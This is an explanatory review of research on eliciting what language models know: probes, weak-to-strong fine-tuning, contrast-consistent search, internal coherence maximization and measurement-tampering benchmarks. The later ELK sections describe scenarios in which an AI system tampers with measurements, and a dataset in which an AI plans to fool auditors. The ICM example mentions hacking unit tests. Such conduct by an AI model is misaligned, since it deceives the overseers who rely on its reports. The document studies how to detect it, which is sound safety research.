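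The examples might instead just show the model how to answer a multiple-choice question. Hase and colleagues tested this with correctly formatted prompts that asked trivial questions, such as which of cheese, apples, carrots and bread is usually yellow. If only the format mattered, these prompts should work as well as any others, but accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best prompt was significantly better than the others. The experiment covered only few-shot prompts on MMLU and StrategyQA, so it doesn't rule out format learning on GSM8k. The zero-shot score there is only 4.8%, so much of the gain from eight examples could come from showing the model how to set out an answer.

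Examples work less well when they are much easier than the test questions. With few-shot prompts, the SGR on college questions was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third-grade science. Hase and colleagues saw some decline with every method.

The models may also have seen some of the test questions in pre-training. Hase and colleagues couldn't check this for Llama-2, and Qwen-72B, another model they tested, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA. If a model has memorised the answer to a hard question, an easy example could prompt it to repeat that answer, which would look like generalisation.

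Easy labels are also usually cheaper and more accurate than hard ones. Hase and colleagues trained linear probes on 10 to 320 questions, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In a second experiment, they assumed hard labels contain twice as many errors as easy ones. Easy labels gave better results on MMLU once 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Both experiments used only probes, and wrong labels might affect fine-tuning differently.

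### Labels from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied labels that contain mistakes. They worked at OpenAI and used a small model to stand in for a person supervising a more capable system. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels.
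3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{large model on weak labels} - \text{small model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{small model}}$$

A large model that copied its supervisor would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that did as well as a model trained on correct labels would have a PGR of 1.

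Using this ceiling means defining what a model knows by how it performs after fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues say the ceiling intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows". If the correct labels also taught the strong model something new, the PGR understates the share of its original knowledge that the weak labels elicited.

The models were base versions from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, all converted to two-way choices, the large models almost always outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students recovered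 only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

PGR is measured from the small model's score, so it can be positive even when training on weak labels makes the large model worse. Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 75% zero-shot, and the ceiling is 90%. If the large model falls to 72% after training on weak labels, its PGR is (72 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 40%. The SGR is measured from the large model's zero-shot score instead, so it is (72 − 75) / (90 − 75), or −20%. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because their untrained large models did better than smaller models with full supervision.

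The large models learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. A matched comparison would have to give the probe those labels too.

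An extra loss term that rewards the large model for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, worked better. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly hurt smaller students. The term seems to work by making the model copy fewer of the supervisor's errors, so two fine-tuning baselines with identical labels can give very different estimates of what a model knows.

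Even without this term, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, although they had more capacity to copy them. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, but a small language model's errors may be unusually hard to copy. Human mistakes may follow simpler patterns that a capable model can learn.

### Probes and prompts with weak labels

Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes on weak labels. According to the summary in Awano and Suzuki's *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), weak labels could elicit capabilities even with the large model's activations frozen, but full fine-tuning worked better. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning makes concepts from pre-training more prominent in the activations, while a probe has to use the activations as they are.

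Awano and Suzuki developed a mathematical version of this explanation for a two-layer network. They assume that pre-training has narrowed each task down to a small subspace with $s$ dimensions, out of $d$ in the whole input, without identifying the exact direction that matters. They prove that training on a weak model's outputs can find that direction in about

$$T \approx s^{3/2}$$

steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number depends on $s$ and not on $d$, so what the network learned in pre-training greatly reduces the number of examples it needs. In this model, fine-tuning can elicit something that a probe on the original features might miss, without having to learn the task from nothing.

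The proof also requires the weak model to have nearly found the right direction, so it doesn't cover supervisors that are badly wrong. In a further theorem, the network keeps its other abilities after weak supervision but loses some after standard fine-tuning. However, that comparison changes more than the labels, because only the weakly supervised network trains on inputs concentrated in the relevant subspace, and only its labels are transformed. Awano and Suzuki tested their results only on synthetic data, so they offer a possible reason for fine-tuning's advantage but don't measure it in language models.

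Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language tasks. With correct labels, zero-shot and five-shot prompts did poorly at most model sizes, but with the largest models, five-shot prompts were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. With weak labels, five-shot prompts matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on the largest models. Fine-tuning with the confidence term did better than both.

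Few-shot prompts gave strong results on Llama-2-70b, perhaps because a large model needs only a few examples to work out the task, and a handful of wrong labels gives it little chance to learn the pattern in its supervisor's errors. A researcher who compares a probe on a large model only with ordinary fine-tuning may therefore miss the strongest simple baseline.

### Spending a fixed labelling budget

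Developers can often buy a few good labels and many poor ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) looked for the best mixture for a given budget. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and, in the main experiment, that a label from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small open model, costs $0.10. They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B with LoRA, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The budget also covered the labels used to decide when to stop training.

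The best mixture depended on the budget, and they describe three regimes:

- *Quantity-dominant* (up to about $64): buy only weak labels, because even these are too few to finish training the model.
- *Mixed* (about $256 to $512): buy many weak labels, then use the rest of the money for correct ones. Further weak labels would add little, but there isn't enough money to train on correct labels alone.
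- *Quality-dominant* (about $1,024 and above): buy only, or mostly, correct labels.

The table gives each method's average accuracy on three datasets, using the best mixture within its budget. All the tasks are two-way choices, so guessing would score 50%.

| Llama-3 8B, % correct | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt only | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
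| Fine-tuning with a two-shot prompt | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning, correct labels for uncertain cases | 60 | 70 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
| Share of labels that are weak (plain fine-tuning) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

With a $257 budget, weak labels make up 90% of the labels but only around half of the spending, because each correct label costs ten times as much as a weak one.

Adding two solved examples to the prompt during fine-tuning improved accuracy by up to 5 points at the same budget. The largest gain was at $65, where both scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points across repeated runs. The gain was 1 to 3 points at three of the other budgets and zero at $257. At $257, Mallen and Belrose instead gained 2 points by choosing to correctly label the examples on which the model was least certain after training on weak labels.

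Combining the methods helped surprisingly much, given that the few-shot prompt scored only 58% on its own. The quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal, but it made little difference whether the examples in the prompt had weak or correct labels. This suggests that the prompt and the fine-tuning help in different ways. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt makes the task more prominent in the model's activations, so that fine-tuning needs fewer labels to extract the answer.

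Here, the confidence term that worked well for GPT-4 scored the same as plain fine-tuning or a point lower at every budget. This is consistent with its poor results on smaller models in the OpenAI experiments.

A new output layer probably made fine-tuning look worse when labels were scarce. Mallen and Belrose gave Llama-3 one with random weights, so the model had to use some of its labels to learn which output meant "yes". For GPT-4o mini, they had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't allow a new output layer, so they compared the model's own scores for "Yes" and "No" instead. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on MMLU with about ten examples, the fewest the service accepts. It differs from Llama-3 in many other ways, and Mallen and Belrose list the output layer as only one possible reason for this result. But a fine-tuning baseline with only a few dozen labels should probably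 keep the model's original output layer.

Larger Llama models also needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but this many labels didn't reliably work for the 8B model. All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, current models should need even fewer labels, and the choice of prompt may matter more than the choice between probing and fine-tuning.

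The best available baseline for a probe trained on easy or weak labels is therefore probably LoRA with a few solved examples in the prompt, using the same labels for training and for deciding when to stop. The probe's input should include solved examples too. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, it didn't include the ten that had raised the model's own score on MMLU by 8.5 points. Adding them before the question might also improve the activations, and would show how much of the difference between the methods comes from the prompt.

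## Methods that use no labels

Some methods train without any labels, even weak ones from a smaller model. They rely on true answers being consistent with each other. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" must be wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of these methods, a probe called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

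### Training a probe on contradictions

CCS turns each yes/no question into a contrast pair, which is two copies of the question, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". The model reads both, which gives two activation vectors, $h^+$ and $h^-$. One of the two texts is true, but the most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" vector from every "yes" vector, and the average "no" vector from every "no" vector:

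$$\tilde{h}^+ = h^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{h}^- = h^- - \mu^-$$

A made-up example has two questions and one entry of the activations. For "Are cats mammals?", the entry is 5.2 after "yes" and 0.8 after "no". For "Is Sting a police officer?", the entry is 4.8 after "yes" and 1.2 after "no". The averages are 5.0 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no". Subtracting them leaves +0.2 and −0.2 for cats, and −0.2 and +0.2 for Sting. The entry, which depended mostly on the last word before the subtraction, is now positive for true texts and negative for false ones.

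The probe turns each normalised vector into a probability that the text is true, using the same formula as a supervised probe. But its weights come from minimising a loss that contains no labels, averaged over all the questions:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term rewards consistency, since the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by giving every answer a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. The table shows the loss on the Sting question for four possible probes.

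| Probe | $p^+$ ("yes") | $p^-$ ("no") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 on the entry | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Weight of −10 on the entry | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and says "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The first probe therefore answers "no" and the last one "yes", yet their losses are identical. CCS can separate the texts into two groups but can't tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways round on the test set and kept the higher accuracy, so their evaluation did take one bit of information from the labels. (They also describe a way to settle the direction without labels in principle.)

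### The published gain

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and choosing the right ending to a story. The table leaves out a sixth model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| % correct | Zero-shot query | Query with balanced threshold | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
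| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the plain query by 8.4 points on average. Burns and colleagues report a gain of 4 points because they compared CCS with a fairer baseline, a query whose threshold they had moved until half the answers were "yes". More than half of that 4-point gain comes from T5. On the other four models, CCS leads by just under 2 points on average.

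The supervised probe, which was trained on the same activations with labels, was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS. So the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS didn't find.

Better evidence that CCS does more than repeat the model's output comes from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions. Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, expecting the model to imitate the wrong answers. The accuracy of querying the model fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have made the model's output less reliable without leading it to imitate wrong answers. The other models were mostly unaffected.

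### Comparing with a probe that has learned nothing

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared CCS with a different baseline, a probe with random, untrained weights. On some of the easier datasets, these probes averaged 75% accuracy.

Random directions can reach 75% accuracy partly because the last step in the evaluation swaps a probe's answers if its accuracy is below 50%. Without this step, their average accuracy would be 50%, because a random direction is as likely to point towards false texts as towards true ones. But with 400 test questions, the swap would raise the accuracy of coin tosses to only about 52%. The rest of the gain comes from the contrast pairs. After normalisation, truth is one of the main remaining differences between the two texts in a pair, so many directions capture it to some extent.

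Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth, and that he doubted random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are reasonable. Roger used only UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. But a probe that scores 95% is 45 points above guessing and only 20 above a random probe, so more than half of its gain over guessing would come from the contrast pairs and the choice of direction. Burns and colleagues' own results support this. They also used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the normalised pairs differ most, a method that ignores consistency. It scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

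Roger also found that CCS probes often lack the consistency the method is named after. A probe that always gives a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on test questions. The probe would confidently rate both "yes" and "no" as true, or both as false, and still get the answer right because the average leaned slightly toward the correct answer.

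CCS can also find more than one direction. Roger trained 20 probes in sequence, each at right angles to the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second scored 91%. Burns suggested that the 20 probes might sort the questions in roughly the same way. If they do, it wouldn't matter which one a researcher used.

### Finding something other than the truth

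A more serious problem is that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a person, a probe can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible, even though the probe's answers depend only on that property.

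The proof doesn't show that CCS will go wrong in practice, because a linear probe might not be able to compute a given property from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and two other unsupervised methods on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, all three methods did no better than chance at judging whether the review was positive. The other two methods separated "Banana" texts from "Shed" texts instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

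A second experiment used a more natural distraction, a sentence saying that someone called Alice thinks the review is positive (or negative). The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that they might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the text. When the prompt implied Alice's opinion without stating it, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her opinion on the relevant questions, while the other methods mostly still gave the right answers.

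A supervised probe worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. Labels improve a probe's accuracy and also specify which feature it should detect. This second role was hard to notice in the 2022 CCS results because the most prominent feature on clean datasets was usually the right one.

### Fine-tuning with the same objective

The matched baseline for a probe trained without labels is a model fine-tuned without labels. In his talk on the work by Liu and colleagues, Casper mentioned unpublished experiments in which a model fine-tuned with a contrast-consistency objective did better than the probe. He gave no numbers and didn't name the models or datasets, so the result can't be relied on, but it is a reason to run the comparison.

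Even if the greater accuracy on ordinary datasets holds up, it wouldn't answer the objection from Farquhar and colleagues, because their proof is about the loss and applies to whatever is trained on it. A fine-tuned model could learn to detect the word "Banana" at least as easily as a probe could.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give published results for a different kind of unsupervised fine-tuning. In internal coherence maximization (ICM), a pre-trained model labels a set of examples, and the researchers then fine-tune the same model on those labels. ICM searches for the set of labels with the highest score

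$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label after seeing the others in its prompt. The second part stops the search from simply giving every example the same label.

One of Wen and colleagues' examples has two pairs of opposing statements to label true or false. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. If each pair must have one true and one false statement, there are four possible labelings. The labeling that marks honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest, because both labels fit the model's existing concept of harmlessness and each makes the other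 easier to predict. The opposite labeling is equally consistent, but the model gives it a lower probability. ICM can therefore distinguish true from false, which CCS can't do by itself.

The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

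Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three main tasks, each with 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. The tasks were judging solutions to GSM8k maths problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses from the Alpaca dataset.

| Llama 3, % correct | GSM8k (8B) | TruthfulQA (70B) | Alpaca (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
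| Zero-shot query | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| CCS probe, best layer | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuned on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuned on single human annotations | – | – | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned on true labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |

Fine-tuning on true labels is an upper reference point here. ICM is meant for tasks where nobody has true labels, so scoring below that reference is not a reason to reject it. Without the labels, accuracy was 1.1 points lower on both tasks. The Alpaca column has no such reference point, because its training labels came from one annotator each, while the test answers were the majority vote of four. ICM therefore beat fine-tuning on noisy human labels there.

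Results were similar when the labels were put in a long prompt without changing the model's weights. When the task was to pick which of two blog posts had a male author, accuracy was 79.7% with ICM's labels and 80.5% with true labels, compared with about 60% for people.

Some of the gap between fine-tuning on true labels and ICM may come from new information in the labels, which an elicitation method can't supply. Wen and colleagues built an extreme case in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, as they expected, because this preference existed only in the labels.

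The reference point was also harder to reach in a more realistic test. Wen and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to train reward models, which score an assistant's responses, on 5,000 pairs of responses. Human labels gave higher average accuracy than ICM. Most of the reward models did poorly on two difficult test sets, but the one trained on human labels reached 66%. Still, assistants trained with the human-label and ICM reward models scored about the same on average.

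The table shows a large gap between ICM and CCS, but they differ both in their objective and in how much of the model they allow to change. Training a linear probe on ICM's labels would separate the effects of these two differences.

### How much simpler methods achieve

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, which tested how much of ICM's success needs ICM. They used the same datasets and base models with cheaper ways of producing labels:

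- *Random few-shot*: put a few examples with random labels in the prompt.
- *Consistent zero-shot*: take the model's zero-shot answers and correct any contradictions.
- *Bootstrapping*: use the model's answers from one round as the prompt examples for the next.

Random labels worked surprisingly well in prompts. On Alpaca, prompts with a single randomly labeled example scored within about a point of prompts with true labels. On GSM8k, random labels peaked at about 61%, compared with 68% for true labels, and two rounds of bootstrapping recovered much of the difference. Fine-tuning on consistent zero-shot labels worked almost as well as fine-tuning on true labels for Alpaca and GSM8k, but not for TruthfulQA.

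The prompts in the original study also weakened its baseline. They ended in a space, and Llama models tend to predict a number after a space because their tokens for words usually include the space before the word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random few-shot accuracy more. On the blog posts, Wen and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 65% zero-shot and 80% with true labels in the prompt, while Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%. This reduces the gap that an unsupervised method has to close from 15 points to 3, though Shrivastava and colleagues don't know whether the prompt explains all of the difference between the two studies.

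Another problem is that some of ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA may come from leaked labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule for this dataset relied on knowing which answers to a question share the same true label. If one answer is obviously false, the rule can then reveal the labels of the others.

They also couldn't reproduce ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished labelling 256 examples. Wen and colleagues had been suspicious of their own results, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on a different model, so the method evidently can work. But it may be hard to get working without labels to check it against.

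The simple methods fell further behind true labels with more data. GSM8k and Alpaca have over ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on all of these labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't run ICM at this size, so the finding that unsupervised fine-tuning matches true labels has so far been shown only on small training sets.

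### Where the supervision comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why these methods work. It describes ICM and bootstrapping as approximate searches for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pre-trained model. Because the supervision comes from pre-training, the methods should succeed when the model's probabilities are close to the distribution of true answers, and fail when a different pattern of answers fits those probabilities better.

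Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such failures in Llama 3.1. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 points. When they asked whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, had proposed a fix for CCS that groups similar contrast pairs and normalises each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried it on some of their data and didn't think it changed their overall findings.

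Unsupervised methods also performed poorly on unbalanced data. They had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, and none had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, a much easier and unrelated task, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. A few easy labels can evidently help more than a large amount of unlabelled data from the target task.

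Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, so nobody has shown whether unsupervised fine-tuning is harder to mislead than they are. Their datasets are public, and fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on bootstrapped labels for the same examples would provide a baseline.

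## When the training labels are wrong in a systematic way

Wrong labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern. If someone flips a tenth of a dataset's true/false labels at random, a model can't learn which ones were flipped. At best, it gives true statements a probability of 90% and false ones 10%, which still ranks every true statement above every false one. But if every statement of a certain kind has the wrong label, a capable model can learn to recognise that kind and repeat the mistake with full confidence.

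Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the training labels, so systematic errors in those labels can train it to answer wrongly even when it has computed the right answer. This is the strongest argument against relying on plain fine-tuning to find out what a model knows. Probes usually learn from labels too, so the argument doesn't automatically favor them.

### A diamond in a vault

In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the general problem and called it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They assume that an AI system knows what is going on but that people can't trust its output. The task is to find something in its activations that still tracks the truth, including on questions that people can't check.

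Their toy example is a diamond in a vault. Suppose people train a model to predict what the vault's sensors will show. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the sensors, the model may have to work out that the diamond is gone in order to predict the readings. But training rewards it only for predicting the readings correctly.

There may be no general solution. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two mechanisms, such as a diamond that is still there and a rigged sensor, could lead to the same prediction without any efficient way to tell them apart. It discusses probabilistic tests for prime numbers as a possible example. ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so even an exotic counterexample matters. Experiments only measure how well a method does on particular data.

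Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond at the start. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and then three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". These are simplified versions of three of their programs:

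| What happens | Shine | Hardness | Printed contents | Diamond still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protector adds some shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes (real positive) |
| The robber takes the diamond | Fail | Fail | Fail | No (negative) |
| The protector adds a hard rock and rewrites the code for the other two checks, and the robber takes the diamond | Pass | Pass | Pass | No (fake positive) |

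The training data have two parts. The *trusted set* has 5,000 programs built from 29 simple kinds of action that never produce a fake positive, so the measurements always match the truth. The *untrusted set* has 20,000 programs that also use 76 kinds of more complicated action, and 10% of these programs are fake positives. The methods can use the measurements on both sets but not the true answers for the untrusted set. This setup represents a developer who can follow what an AI system does in simple cases but not in complicated ones.

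Training on all 25,000 programs will favour a model that predicts whether all three measurements pass over one that predicts whether the diamond is there, and more data of the same kind won't help. If each model is 99% confident in every prediction, the measurement model's average loss is about 0.01 and the diamond model's is about 0.38. The difference comes from the 2,000 fake positives, where the labels match the measurements, so the diamond model's loss on each is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6.

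### Two ways to fine-tune

Roger and colleagues tried two fine-tuning baselines. *Fine-tuning on the trusted set* uses only correct labels, but "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements pass" fit those labels equally well, so the data don't determine which of the two the model will apply to unfamiliar programs. *Fine-tuning on the untrusted set* uses both sets and trains the model to predict each measurement and whether they all pass. This baseline can still detect some tampering if the model happens to be less confident about fake positives.

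Each method's score was its AUROC at ranking real positives above fake ones. A model that predicted every measurement perfectly and with equal confidence would score only 0.5, because every measurement passes in both groups. The ceiling was a probe trained on the true answers, which the other methods were not given.

The diamond test set leaves out cases in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have passed without it. A method can therefore score well by detecting tampering, even if it doesn't elicit the truth about where the diamond is. Roger and colleagues accept this because detecting either tampering or the diamond's location could remove an AI system's incentive to tamper.

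### Probes on a fine-tuned model

The probing techniques all add a linear probe to the model already fine-tuned to predict the measurements. They differ in which examples the probe sees:

| Technique | Training examples | What the probe learns to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-set probe | Trusted set | Examples that pass every measurement from the rest |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Trusted set, and untrusted examples with conflicting measurements | Consistent measurements from conflicting ones |
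| Dirtiness probing | Examples from both sets that pass every measurement | Trusted examples from untrusted ones |
| Probing after concept erasure (PACE) | Trusted set, with one direction removed from the activations | Examples that pass every measurement from the rest |

Probing for evidence of tampering relies on failed attempts. If the hardness check passes and the shine check fails, something has probably interfered with one of them. The hope is that a probe that detects failed tampering will also detect successful tampering. Dirtiness probing assumes that fake positives look even less like the trusted examples than real positives do.

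PACE tries to stop the probe from falling back on the measurements. It takes the average activations of untrusted examples that pass every measurement, subtracts the average for the others, and scales the result to a vector $n$ of length 1. It then removes that direction from every activation vector $z$:

$$\pi(z) = z - \langle z, n \rangle\, n$$

For example, if $z = (3, 4)$ and $n = (1, 0)$, then $\pi(z) = (0, 4)$. A linear probe can no longer use the direction $n$ to predict whether the measurements pass, so it has to fit the trusted labels using something else, which might be whether the diamond is present.

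Roger and colleagues also tried a more careful kind of fine-tuning. *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model to predict individual measurements on all the data, but leaves untrusted examples that pass every measurement out of the training for the combined prediction. The combined prediction then never gets rewarded for calling a fake positive a success. (One sentence in the paper has the exclusion the other way round, but the formula and the appendix agree on this version.)

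### Where the probes won

The other three datasets replace the vault with different tasks. In *generated stories*, an AI system describes its plan to meet a profit target, and sometimes plans to fool the auditors instead. GPT-4 supplies both the auditors' findings and the "true" outcome. In *text properties*, the task is to tell whether a passage meets a condition that would trigger certain edits. The measurements check for signs of those edits, but other conditions can also produce those signs. In *function correctness*, the measurements are test cases, and a fake positive is a wrong function that passes all of them.

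| Dataset | Model | AUROC for predicting measurements | Result against the fine-tuning baselines | Result against the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Codegen 350M | 0.93–0.97 | Three probing techniques and exclusion fine-tuning win | Short by at most 0.07 |
| Generated stories | Pythia 1.4B | 0.91–0.92 | Three probing techniques win | Well short |
| Text properties | MPT 7B | 0.75–0.84 | Evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes win | Well short |
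| Function correctness | Codegen 2B | 0.77–0.80 | Baselines win | Well short |

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. PACE had a somewhat higher average AUROC than exclusion fine-tuning but varied more between versions of the dataset.

Roger and colleagues describe these results inconsistently, writing in one place that no technique comes close to the ceiling and in another that four do. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the best probe, at 0.93, is at most 0.07 below the ceiling, which is close by most standards. But it also ranks 7% of pairs the wrong way round, which would be seven times as many mistakes as necessary if the ceiling were 0.99. Both descriptions are defensible, and the difference between them matters most to someone who needs to catch nearly every case of tampering.

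On the generated stories, some methods that train on trusted examples had an AUROC well below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones more often than not. Stories in the untrusted set often involve hacking or forgery that really does make money, which may have misled models trained only on simple stories. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, but a developer would need some correct labels from the untrusted set to know to reverse them. Contrast-consistent search also needs some correct labels to determine which end of its direction means "true".

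The function-correctness result is harder to interpret. The model predicted the test results poorly, and even training on the true answers gave low scores, so it may not have contained much knowledge for a probe to find. Measurements in this dataset also usually conflict without any tampering, because a function that passes three tests out of five is usually just wrong. Roger and colleagues note that neither this dataset nor the text properties dataset contains strong evidence of failed tampering, which their best technique was designed to use.

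### Why this isn't simply probing against fine-tuning

Every probe in the comparison reads a model that had already been fine-tuned on the measurements, so the probes' higher scores on three of the four datasets don't show that probes beat fine-tuning. The successful methods used fine-tuning to make the model represent what was happening in the vault, then used a probe to select the right part of that representation. These methods use the training data better, and most of the improvement could come from the choice of examples rather than from the probe.

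One experiment by Roger and colleagues isolates the effect of training more of the model. They kept the same examples and labels for evidence of tampering, but trained the whole model instead of only a probe. Training the whole model did worse on the diamond and text-properties datasets. This is the most direct evidence here that changing less of the model helps, presumably because full fine-tuning can produce a shortcut for spotting conflicting measurements that is unrelated to successful tampering. They don't give the size of the difference, and they point out that full fine-tuning could still work better when the relevant information isn't linearly represented.

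The baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. Fine-tuning on the trusted set worked slightly better when it started from the model trained on the untrusted set than from the original pre-trained model. That version has the same two-stage training as the probes, so it is a fairer comparison. The researchers also used the true answers to decide which techniques to include in the main part of the paper. This somewhat favors the techniques, since a new method that failed could have been left out.

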